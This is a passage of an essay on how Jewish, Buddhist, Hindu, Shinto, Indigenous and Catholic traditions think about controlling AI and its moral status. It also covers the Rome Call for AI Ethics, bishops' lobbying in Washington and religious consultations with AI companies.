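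The best-known version takes place in Prague, where Rabbi Judah Loew, who died in 1609, makes a clay golem to protect the city's Jews and puts it to rest every Friday before the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and in the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, which uses Loew's Hebrew title, the golem grows and rampages until Loew pulls the name of God out of its mouth. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, finds no trace of this golem in Loew's own writings, in those of his contemporaries, or in a 1745 biography of him. The earliest written evidence dates from 1836. A 1909 book attributed to Loew's son-in-law was a hoax.

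### A computer named Golem

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, called the machine the modern counterpart of Prague's golem in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He was interested in machines that learn, such as a checkers program that came to beat its programmer. But he was most frightened by the obedience of machines, which he thought might grant what people asked for rather than what they wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener also distrusted people who hoped a machine would relieve them of responsibility for a dangerous decision, a worry that Pope Leo and the evangelicals came to share.

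Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, persuaded the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot to call its new computer Golem Aleph, or Golem I, and spoke at its dedication in June 1965. According to the National Library of Israel, he called it progress that the computer needed only zero and one, whereas the old golem came to life through the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. He also doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, but said the new one seemed able to learn. He closed by telling the computer to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". Elijah had feared such destruction from his own golem in Chelm.

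The comparison between golems and AI works best for control. Elijah's golem kept growing stronger, and by the time he acted, it could hurt him. In the Prague story the method of control works, but a busy man forgets to use it. An AI company could likewise wait too long or let a routine check lapse. In a footnote to *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019) suggests that restraining AI may prove harder than creating it.

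The comparison fails in other respects. Zeira tested Rava's man by talking to him, and a modern chatbot would pass that test. A golem has one body, one master and one name to remove, while a company that publishes an AI model for download cannot recall the copies. Elijah also knew which part to remove, and nobody can yet identify such a part in a large language model.

In *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (The Jewish Link, 2025), Rabbi Gil Student is frustrated that Jewish discussion of AI so often begins and ends with the golem, because the texts are stories that nobody has to take literally and the arguments fall short of normal legal standards. Still, he thinks they help people ask how to live among beings that fit no existing legal category. According to The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, golems have only a small place in Jewish thought, even among mystics.

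### What rabbis have ruled

Nevins wrote his paper as a responsum for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 0 in June 2019. Nevins uses the golem mainly to decide whether a robot can perform a religious duty, and concludes that it may bring a prayer book to someone who cannot walk but cannot pray in her place. He turns to ordinary law for the question of control.

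The Talmud rules that there is no agent for a transgression, so if a man sends a friend to steal, the friend is the thief. Rav Sama explained that this applies only when the agent could have refused. A courtyard cannot refuse goods that someone leaves in it, so its owner is liable. A machine cannot refuse either, which would make its user responsible. But Nevins admits that a system that gathers its own information is more than a tool, and that Jewish law is lenient about some indirect harm. He quotes Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, who warned that a clever thief could use indirect methods to commit a perfect crime and urged leading rabbis to close this loophole. Nevins suggests being lenient on ritual matters and strict about harm to others.

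Nevins concludes that only humans may make life-and-death decisions and that they must supervise AI and authorise lethal actions. This is stricter than the "oversight or review" that American evangelicals had asked for two months earlier. He would prefer to have no autonomous weapons that target people, though he accepts automatic defences against missiles. He also mentions the scholar Nadav Berman Shifman's argument from Genesis 9:6, the verse that Ashkenazi used against the golem. Berman Shifman argues that since human blood may be shed only "by a human", a machine may not shed it.

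Driverless cars need a different rule because they may have no time to ask anyone. If a death is unavoidable, Nevins would let the car protect its own occupants. He relies on Rabbi Akiva's ruling that a traveller in the desert with enough water for only one person may drink it himself. Mois Navon, a rabbi who helped design the first chip at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, said in ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026) that ethicists should help write the rules, because carmakers care only about profit and drivers only about saving their own lives. Nevins's rule matches the preference Navon attributes to drivers.

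Orthodox rabbis have concentrated on who may decide Jewish law. In one Talmudic story, a heavenly voice takes sides in a legal dispute, and Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah is "not in the heavens", meaning that human scholars must settle it by argument. In JNS's *The creeping dangers of AI*, Rabbi Goldschmidt applies this phrase to chatbots and says humans should rule on unclear cases. Muftis reached much the same position by requiring an accountable scholar. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but warns people not to treat it as a legal authority. *איך פוסקים הלכה על AI?* (Amar, 2026) reports that the Zomet Institute in Israel finished its first course on Jewish law and technology for rabbis in July 2026.

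Some leaders of Haredi Judaism, the strictest part of Orthodoxy, want their followers to avoid AI. JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence* reported that more than a dozen of the movement's rabbis banned AI in 2023. In February 2026, rabbis of the Gur dynasty forbade any interaction with it, calling it "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*. Between these two bans, rabbis meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, called for a communal fast. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* describes their reasons. Their main concern was that people who get used to flattering chatbots will struggle with disagreement in real life, including at home. They also feared text services that bring the internet to phones without browsers. Finally, they objected that AI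 lets people skip *ameilut*, the toil of studying the Torah, so that a man who gets a Sabbath talk from AI misses the holy part even if the talk is good.

These bans concern Jewish souls and households and place no requirements on AI developers. They may not last. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies Haredi communities, told Keene that in 2012 rabbis wanted to ban the internet outright but soon settled for filters. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, notes that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood meeting. Student (2026) wants communities that will not accept a ban to teach children to write with AI rather than let it write for them. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), Sara Wolkenfeld of the online library Sefaria says that "it's not clear whose job it is to think about this". The Conservative responsum therefore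 remains the most detailed rabbinic case for human control, and it rests more on the laws of agency and killing than on any account of creation.

### Buddhists and the person who digs the pit

Buddhists do not believe that a God made the world, so in their view an engineer cannot usurp a creator's place. They ask whether an action causes suffering and what the person intended by it. The Buddha equated intention with karma, action that has moral consequences for the person who performs it. If an AI system has no intentions, it creates no karma, but the people who use it still do.

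Early Buddhist commentators listed several ways to kill, including using one's own hands, ordering someone else to do it, throwing a weapon, and setting a fixed device such as a pit. Someone who digs a pit hoping that a person will fall in and die is responsible for the death, even if he is asleep at home when it happens. Autonomous weapons fit the category of fixed devices well. A Buddhist can therefore hold commanders responsible for the deaths these weapons cause without believing in the image of God or human dominion over creation.

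Buddhist teaching is harder to apply to accidents. The commentators hold that killing requires an intention to kill, so an engineer whose system kills someone by mistake has not committed the same act as one who meant to kill. Exodus is stricter with an owner who ignored warnings that his ox was dangerous. Buddhists do condemn heedlessness, but they treat it as a fault of character, which is harder to regulate.

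Soraj Hongladarom, a Thai philosopher, sets a more demanding standard in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* (2020). He thinks that technical and ethical excellence belong together, and that a good AI system should help to relieve suffering. By that standard, a product that works perfectly but makes its users miserable would fall short, even if no single bad decision was to blame.

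The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori contradicts the evangelicals more directly. In *The Buddha in the Robot* he argued that robots share the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, and that humans gain no dignity by subjugating machines. He still expected people to use machines with great care, because he thought people who mistreat their tools also harm themselves. He wanted users to control themselves at least as much as they controlled the robot.

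### Hindu views of mind and duty

Hindus disagree about creation. Many worship a creator, and followers of the thirteenth-century theologian Madhva hold that God and the world are distinct. Followers of Advaita Vedanta, the school of the eighth-century philosopher Shankara, teach that one consciousness, *brahman*, underlies everything. In their view, the intellect is a fine kind of matter that seems conscious only because consciousness shines on it, as a bucket of water seems bright in the sun.

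On this account a machine could reason brilliantly and have no inner life, so intelligence counts for even less than it does in Catholic teaching. The computer scientist Subhash Kak, who draws on Indian philosophy, has argued that machines will not become conscious. Another Advaitin could reply that if a brain can reflect consciousness, perhaps a chip can too. The doctrine doesn't specify what a thing needs in order to reflect consciousness.

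Hindus have a separate argument for human control in the *Bhagavad Gita*, where Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. A judge who took this seriously could not hand her cases to a program merely because it judged better. This is close to the evangelical argument about the trustee, but it does not depend on a God who entrusted the duty. The *Gita* also ties duty to a person's place in society, and Hindus have long used the teaching to defend caste, so people can also use the argument to protect professions that ought to change.

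A story in the *Bhagavata Purana* is more useful than the golem for thinking about control. The god Shiva grants a demon the power to kill anyone whose head he touches, and the demon decides to try it on Shiva. Shiva cannot take the power back and has to run, until Vishnu saves him by persuading the demon to touch his own head. Elijah of Chelm could stop his golem by removing the name, but Shiva had kept no way to stop the demon from using the power. A company that releases a dangerous model to the public is in Shiva's position, and it cannot rely on anyone to rescue it.

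### Tools with spirits

In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, people honour *kami*, often translated as "gods". The eighteenth-century scholar Motoori Norinaga applied the word to anything extraordinary and awe-inspiring, including mountains, seas and animals, and stressed that some kami are evil. A very powerful AI might count as a kami, but that would not make it trustworthy. People approach a dangerous kami with rites and caution, and do not expect to command it.

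The Japanese researcher Naho Kitano traced her country's robotics to this kind of animism, the belief that spirits dwell in natural things and objects. She wrote in 2007 that Japanese people extended the belief to everyday tools, whose spirits live in harmony with their owners. In a medieval Japanese tale, however, households throw out their old tools at the year's end, and the tools turn into demons and kill people in revenge. Buddhist powers subdue the demons, who repent, take up religious practice and reach enlightenment.

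The golem goes wrong because it grows too strong or its master forgets a routine, and the master has to destroy it. In the Japanese story, the tools go wrong because their owners treated them badly, and the remedy is to teach them better. Humans end up safe in both, but the Japanese story offers considerable support for training and little for a shutdown switch. It also depends on the tools sincerely repenting, which AI developers cannot assume their systems would do.

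In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), the Indigenous writers Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite apply Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas to AI. They would include AI in a circle of relationships that already includes animals, rivers and stones. Kin have obligations to each other, and people owe something to the land that supplied a computer's metals. The writers demand accountability for mining as well as for decisions, and they reject the premise that humans are in charge of everything else. Leaders of several Asian religions signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima in 2024, but a shared charter hides such differences.

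### Do animist cultures welcome robots?

The entrepreneur Joi Ito made the popular case in a 2018 essay, *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*. He contrasted Shinto, in which objects may have spirits, with the biblical tradition, which he said sets humans above everything else and so makes them fear losing that position. If he is right, Japanese people should be more at ease with robots than people in countries with a Christian past.

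Survey evidence offers little support for this. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the respondents came from online communities devoted to Sony's robot dog, so they were not typical of their countries' populations. Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but in tests of automatic associations both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

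Countries' use of robots doesn't follow religion either. In 2023 South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to the International Federation of Robotics, while Germany had 429 and Japan 419. Car and electronics factories explain those figures better than belief in spirits does. A 2024 Ipsos survey found that 83 per cent of people in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent in the United States. These Asian countries look more hopeful about AI, but they don't share a religion, since Indonesia is mostly Muslim and Thailand mostly Buddhist.

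Animism could still matter for something narrower than general approval, such as the funerals a Japanese temple has held for hundreds of robot dogs. Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot preacher named Mindar in 2019. Tensho Goto, one of its priests, said that Buddhists follow a path and do not need to believe in a God, so a machine could represent the Buddha as well as a tree could. But Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) found that temple visitors who heard Mindar preach thought it less credible than a human priest and gave less money.

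## How religious bodies press for oversight: the Rome Call, lobbying and talks with companies

In 2024, Buddhist and Hindu leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which a Vatican academy, an Israeli rabbi and IBM have also signed. They could do so because its drafters had left out nearly everything the signatories disagree about, including God. Religious bodies have also lobbied legislators and talked privately with AI companies. These efforts usually leave out some of the doctrine, and it is often hard to tell whether they have changed what anyone does.

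### The Rome Call and its secular twin

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that John Paul II founded to defend the value of human life, published the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry signed it with the Academy that day.

Catholic teaching on AI usually starts from Genesis. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) instead starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. It quotes the declaration's first article, that people are born free and equal and have reason and conscience, and never mentions God or creation. In 1948 Brazil's delegates proposed adding to that article that humans are created in the image and likeness of God, but they withdrew the proposal after other countries objected.

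A little Catholic colouring remains. The drafters call the earth "our common and shared home", which echoes the subtitle of Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. (A line about AI and sustainable food systems probably owes more to the FAO.)

The Rome Call's practical requests are sensible and fairly general. It proposes a "duty of explanation", so that someone refused a loan by an algorithm can learn the logic behind the decision. It says people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and it calls for new regulation of riskier technologies such as facial recognition. It also asks for offline services for elderly people as other services move online. It ends with six principles for "algor-ethics", its term for ethics that developers build in from the design stage.

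Ministers of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) nine months before the Rome Call. The Recommendation's five secular principles cover many of the same topics.

| Rome Call principle | What it asks for | Nearest OECD principle of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must in principle be explainable | Transparency and explainability |
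| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count and everyone can benefit | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Responsibility | Designers and deployers act responsibly and openly | Accountability |
| Impartiality | No creating bias or acting on it | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Reliability | Systems work reliably | Robustness, security and safety |
| Security and privacy | Systems are secure and respect users' privacy | Robustness, security and safety, with privacy under human-centred values |

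People can reach the Rome Call's six principles without creation doctrine. Officials have done so, as has IBM, which says its own corporate principles contain all six. The OECD text describes its subject as the "responsible stewardship" of AI, but does not suggest that the steward answers to an owner.

The Vatican's remaining differences from the OECD mostly concern what machines are. The Rome Call calls for technology that supports people and does not gradually replace them, and it describes AI systems as technologies that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human". The OECD defines an AI system by what it does, without addressing its nature. An atheist could accept the Vatican's phrase as a plain observation, but for a Catholic it follows from what a human being is, however clever the machine.

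The OECD's secular AI principles are stricter than the Rome Call on human control. In 2019 OECD ministers called for anyone harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the result, seven years before Pope Leo made a similar demand. In 2024, according to the OECD, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The Rome Call contains no requirement that anyone be able to stop a machine, although dominion and stewardship would have given the Vatican good reasons to include one.

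### What a signature commits a company to

In the charter, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. *The Call*, from the RenAIssance Foundation, which Pope Francis set up in 2021 to promote this work, is firmer. It says that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, and it tightens two of them. AI systems once had to be explainable "in principle" and must now be "understandable to all". Designers once had to proceed responsibly, and now somebody must always take responsibility for what a machine does. No large language model meets the tightened rule on transparency, since even its developers don't fully understand how it works, so every signatory that sells one is in breach if the rule is meant literally.

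Nobody seems to check whether companies that sign the Rome Call keep to it. The RenAIssance Foundation describes no audits, no reports that companies must file and no way of expelling a signatory, and its *Mission Report* (2024) gives its purpose as promoting reflection on how new technologies affect human life. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president at the launch, said that signing brings costs and an industrial commitment, according to the Foundation's *Speeches*, but outsiders have no way to see whether a company has taken these on. The OECD's recommendation isn't legally binding either, but it instructs a committee to report on how countries are carrying it out, and the committee's 2024 report led ministers to revise the text.

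In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, wrote a voluntary code of principles for American companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. Signatories filed reports, and a consulting firm graded them. Ten years later Sullivan concluded that the code had failed to end apartheid and told the companies to leave. The Rome Call is also voluntary but has no such reports or grades, so its sponsors would find it much harder than Sullivan did to notice if it were failing.

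Fortune (2020) expected critics to complain that the charter was vague and lacked enforcement. The Next Web reported that such initiatives in general are accused of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt soft principles to deflect criticism and ward off laws. The religious signatories seem to have shared some of this worry. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) names the two men who signed on 10 January 2023 as Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's council and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. In a joint statement that day, quoted in the USCCB's *North Star*, the participants said that "voluntary regulation is insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress". The charter itself was voluntary, so presumably they saw it as a step towards law.

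Cisco, which makes networking equipment, signed the Rome Call in April 2024 (Vatican, 2024). Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England, and Vatican News (2024) reported that he spoke of people as created by God, which the charter does not do. In July 2024, sixteen more signatories, among them Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís, joined at a meeting of religious leaders in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. In the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the organisers concluded that the Rome Call represents "most people on the planet", because 85 per cent of the world's people belong to a religion and leaders of all the major religions had now signed. This overstates its support, since most of those religions have nobody who can sign for all their members, and hardly any of the members will have heard of the charter.

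The chip company Qualcomm signed the Rome Call in June 2025, and the software company Salesforce signed in October. At the Salesforce ceremony, the company's chief legal officer mentioned Agentforce, its line of AI agents, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). In that announcement, the Academy lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm among earlier signatories but does not mention OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose models are the strongest on public sale. Google was already absent in 2020, according to Fortune. On 16 November 2026, the Academy signed an agreement with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace to work together on AI ethics, the RenAIssance Foundation reports.

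### Letters to Washington

In June 2025 several committee chairmen of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) wrote to Congress to ask for laws on artificial intelligence. The USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025) says they wanted a regulatory framework "informed by ethical principles and reasonable policy considerations". Jersey Catholic reports that their concerns include lost jobs, unfair screening of loan and immigration applicants, data centres' energy use, and human control over weapons. The bishops called the list an "initial reflection". It resembles what a trade union or consumer group might send, apart from the appeal to human life and dignity in the covering statement.

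Much of the argument in Washington has been about *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress has passed little AI legislation and the states have passed a good deal, so a federal override could leave companies with hardly any rules. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The idea came back a few months later in a defence bill and a draft presidential order, and members of Congress cited the Senate vote in a letter to their leaders (Matsui, 2025). President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December.

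In a March 2026 letter to the House of Representatives, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB, 2026) preferred the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, to a House bill that would override state laws. The bishops appealed to the Church's belief that the family is the basic institution of society, since the Senate bill gives parents tools to supervise their children online. Their preference also fits the principle of subsidiarity, which here weighs against a national override that the technology industry wanted.

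Pope Leo's encyclical gave religious lobbyists a text to cite. *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026) reports that the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about its implications for AI policy eight days after the Vatican released it. In September 2026 the US bishops formed a task force on AI and met technology executives, according to *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026). More than a dozen bishops then went to the Capitol on 16 September to ask for safety rules, and they were still pressing for the Kids Online Safety Act, which they had backed in March (Scanlon, 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*).

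In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They welcomed AI tools that could cure diseases but opposed building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Both men had advised Trump on religious matters, so their letter could reach people who might ignore a Catholic bishop. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, which also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America, so the endorsers probably don't share a doctrine of creation.

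Another endorser, the Future of Life Institute, is a secular group that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. It also funds *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, which offers free courses for churches and mosques. The project is run by AI and Faith, an interfaith network, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Each course has five units of an hour or two, covering the technology and theology. Volunteers tried them out at places such as Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena and Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland. The organisers want members to take part in policy debates and expect people in the same group to reach different conclusions.

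This money makes it harder to attribute religious pressure on AI to doctrine alone. A secular group worried about AI sought allies who could explain the worry in religious terms. There is nothing underhand about that, and the organisers state who pays. But if a congregation in Pasadena later writes to its senator, the letter will reflect the institute's organising as well as the congregation's beliefs about Genesis.

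### Weapons and the launch decision

In July 2026 the Vatican hosted Nobel laureates, politicians and religious figures at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) says the organisers presented the meeting as a way to put Leo's encyclical into practice. On 16 July participants signed a Rome Declaration on Rome's Capitoline Hill. Its full title, given in ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, includes "Unarmed and Disarming Peace", a phrase from Leo's first speech as pope. Bartonitschek, in *Rom*, a report for the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress, says 200 scientists, politicians and church representatives want binding rules on AI and humans alone to decide on war and the use of nuclear weapons.

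Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who runs the diocese of Rome for the pope, gave the reason in Catholic terms. According to Kathpress' *"Römische Friedenserklärung" zu KI und Atomwaffen unterzeichnet*, he said that no machine, algorithm or autonomous system may make decisions on which humanity's survival depends, and that AI's speed cannot cancel the value of conscience. The laureates could sign the declaration without sharing his account of conscience, and so could some governments. In November 2024, then US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping had already agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

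Human control of nuclear weapons also falls short of what the Church's own teaching requires. Pope Francis said in Hiroshima in 2019 that possessing nuclear weapons is immoral, and the Vatican has joined the treaty that bans them. On that teaching, a president who orders a launch after careful thought does something terrible, and having a conscience makes the act worse. Keeping machines out of launch decisions is well worth doing because it makes an accidental war less likely, but the weapons remain. *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) describes religious groups that have responded to AI by renewing their calls for disarmament. Their calls come at a bad time, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

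### Talks with the companies

The Vatican has also approached the industry directly. For nearly a decade it has held private conversations, called the Minerva Dialogues, with executives from Silicon Valley companies, including Google and LinkedIn. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* presents them as the background to the encyclical's launch. Because the meetings are private, outsiders can't say what the executives learned from them, but the effect on the Church is easier to see. Speaking to the participants in March 2023, Francis warned against letting algorithms shut out compassion, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. Three years later Leo used almost the same words in the encyclical.

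The most visible meeting took place on 25 May 2026, when Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke beside the pope at the presentation of the encyclical. Olah admitted that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence the people who build AI, and he asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Outsiders can hold Anthropic to these public statements. But a company gains respectability from sharing a platform with a pope, whether or not it accepts the criticism. On the same panel the theologian Anna Rowlands asked how people can resist "distorting concentrations of power in the hands of the few", and Anthropic is one of those few.

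The Associated Press' *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that AI companies have also asked religious people to help them decide how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic said in May that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from "more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups", without listing them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view.

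Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks companies misunderstand religion because they tend to treat it as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. That suits religions built around scripture, which in practice means Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but it distorts traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. A Shinto priest who conducts rites for a mountain's spirit, for example, may have very little to offer a company that wants a list of principles, and the company could easily conclude that Shinto has nothing to teach its model.

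Averaging moral views may also produce a morality that nobody holds. Suppose a hospital patient asks a chatbot whether she may refuse a blood transfusion. A Jehovah's Witness would say she must, most other believers would say she may but shouldn't, and some would say refusing is a sin. No midpoint between these answers is worth giving, and weighting each view by its number of followers would give the Witnesses' view almost no influence. A chatbot could explain the disagreement and ask what the patient believes, as a good hospital chaplain probably would, but it would need to know each tradition separately.

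Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, defends the company. She found its staff intellectually curious and more rigorous about religion than those at other technology companies she had dealt with. She may be right about them, but that would not answer Keane's objection, which is about what happens to a tradition once somebody turns it into instructions for a machine.

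These consultations are in some tension with the Catholic teaching that a machine cannot have a conscience. But a priest who advises on a chatbot's morals need not think he is giving it one, just as trainers teach guide dogs to behave well without supposing that the dogs understand traffic law. Advice also falls well short of oversight, because the company decides whom to invite and which advice to keep, and can stop asking.

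### Has any law or product changed?

*Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue*, published in the journal *Laws* in September 2025, offers a theory of what this activity achieves. In design, *friction* is anything that makes a person slow down, such as a prompt asking whether you have read an article before you share it. Officials in Boston once used a mathematical model to set school starting times without consulting parents first, a process that needed more friction. The article, by an Emory scholar, argues that religious groups add friction to AI through the tools they build themselves, debates about ethics, and regulation. They question the industry's assumption that speed and profit come first, and they make other people stop and justify themselves.

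The idea that religious leaders create friction is persuasive as a description of what they are trying to do, but weaker as a claim about results, which would need evidence that something slowed down. The Emory scholar argues that companies which sign the Rome Call find it harder to escape accountability because they have made a public commitment. That would be true if anyone compared their conduct with the commitment. IBM, which says it already held the same principles, may have met no resistance. The scholar concedes that few religious groups have taken definite positions on concrete regulatory proposals, and that the effect "remains to be seen".

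The clearest case of religious pressure changing a product happened inside the Church. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains Catholic doctrine, launched a chatbot that appeared as a priest named Father Justin. It told users that it could hear confessions and grant absolution, which in Catholic teaching only an ordained man can do. Catholics protested, and within 48 hours the organisation had turned the character into a layman called Justin. Unlike a bishop who complains to OpenAI, the protesters could point to an obvious breach of a definite doctrine, and they were dealing with an organisation whose customers were all Catholics.

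Among the major AI companies, the nearest case is Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a long document on how the model should think and behave. When the company published a new version in January 2026, it thanked outside readers including two Catholic clergymen, the California priest Brendan McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture department. They may well have improved the document, but without the earlier drafts and their comments, outsiders cannot tell which sentences, if any, are there because of them.

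Influence on governments is just as hard to trace. Paolo Benanti, the friar who coined "algorethics", has advised both the Italian government and the United Nations, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, used his word in a speech at the UN. Italy passed a national law on AI in September 2025, but the commission that Benanti chaired dealt with journalism and publishing. In the United States, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote came three weeks after the bishops' first letter to Congress. Given that margin, the vote would almost certainly have gone the same way without them, since state officials and children's groups were also fighting the ban. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, cites Pope Leo's warnings while attacking a federal override, which shows that the pope is useful to a politician who already opposes one.

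There is no public evidence that any government has changed a law on AI, or that any major company has changed a product, because a religious body asked. Religious pressure could still have worked without any public record, for instance through employees. AI and Faith runs discussions for technology workers, and an engineer who refuses a project after attending one will not usually say why in public.

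The bishops do have one means of pressure that people could trace, which is their investment policy. At their November 2026 meeting in Baltimore they revised the investment guidelines that their conference and many other Catholic institutions use. The new rule bars investment in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person" (Stanley 2026, *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*). The bishops decide which companies fail. Depending on how strictly they read the rule, it could exclude most of the largest companies on the American stock market or none at all. If the conference sells its shares in a named company, the company's executives will at least know which doctrine led to the sale and what it cost them.

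## Whether creation doctrine rules out moral status for AI

The American bishops' investment rule protects the dignity of human persons. Nearly all the religious bodies that have lobbied on AI assume that machines have no dignity to protect, and a few have come close to saying so. American evangelicals, for example, denied in 2019 that technology could have moral agency. But moral agency, the ability to do right and wrong, is different from moral status, which a being has if people can wrong it. A baby has moral status without moral agency, and the same might be true of a machine.

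### The argument from image or soul

Believers rarely set out their denial in steps, but it usually comes down to this:

1. Only a being that bears God's image or has a soul has moral status.
2. Only God can give the image or a soul.
3. God does not give either to things that people make.
4. People make AI systems, so AI systems have no moral status.

The argument that AI lacks moral status because only God can give it also needs the claim that God does not give it to AI. People often leave this claim out. Even if only a king can grant titles, he may have granted one to a foreigner.

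Animals challenge an earlier step in the argument, the premise that only beings made in God's image have moral status. They don't bear God's image, yet Proverbs praises the righteous man who looks after his animals' needs, the Talmud discusses a duty to relieve their pain, and in one hadith God punishes a woman for locking up a cat until it starved. A believer can reply that cruelty to animals is wrong only because it makes people cruel to each other, and Thomas Aquinas came close to saying so. This reply saves the argument, but it implies that the woman did the cat itself no wrong. The Anglican theologian Andrew Linzey rejected that view in *Animal Theology* (1994), which defends animal rights on Christian grounds.

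Believers could also respond that animals have moral status because they have souls. Aquinas thought animals have a lower kind of soul, which lets them perceive and feel but not reason. But he taught that God directly creates only the human soul. He thought an animal's soul arises from its matter by natural causes, and that some animals came from rotting matter without parents. If a soul of that sort is enough for moral status, believers can no longer rule it out for AI on the ground that only God gives souls.

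Aquinas's followers have a better reply, which goes back to Aristotle. An axe has a shape and a use, but the wood and iron in it remain wood and iron, and the axe does nothing for its own sake. A living thing holds itself together and grows from within. On this view an AI system is many chips that people have arranged for their own purposes, so, like an axe, it has no soul.

This reply is about how a thing is organised, so it doesn't exclude everything people make. In 2010 Craig Venter's team put a genome they had synthesised into a bacterium, and the cell lived and divided. Catholic teaching on in vitro fertilisation also makes it hard to treat human manufacture as the obstacle to moral status. The Vatican's doctrinal office condemned the practice in 1987, but the same document insisted that everyone must accept a child conceived this way as a gift of God's goodness. A Catholic will answer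 that the technician only assists in begetting a human and doesn't make one. That is true, but the teaching still implies that God gives souls on occasions people arrange, including ones the Church condemns.

### Where God may put a soul

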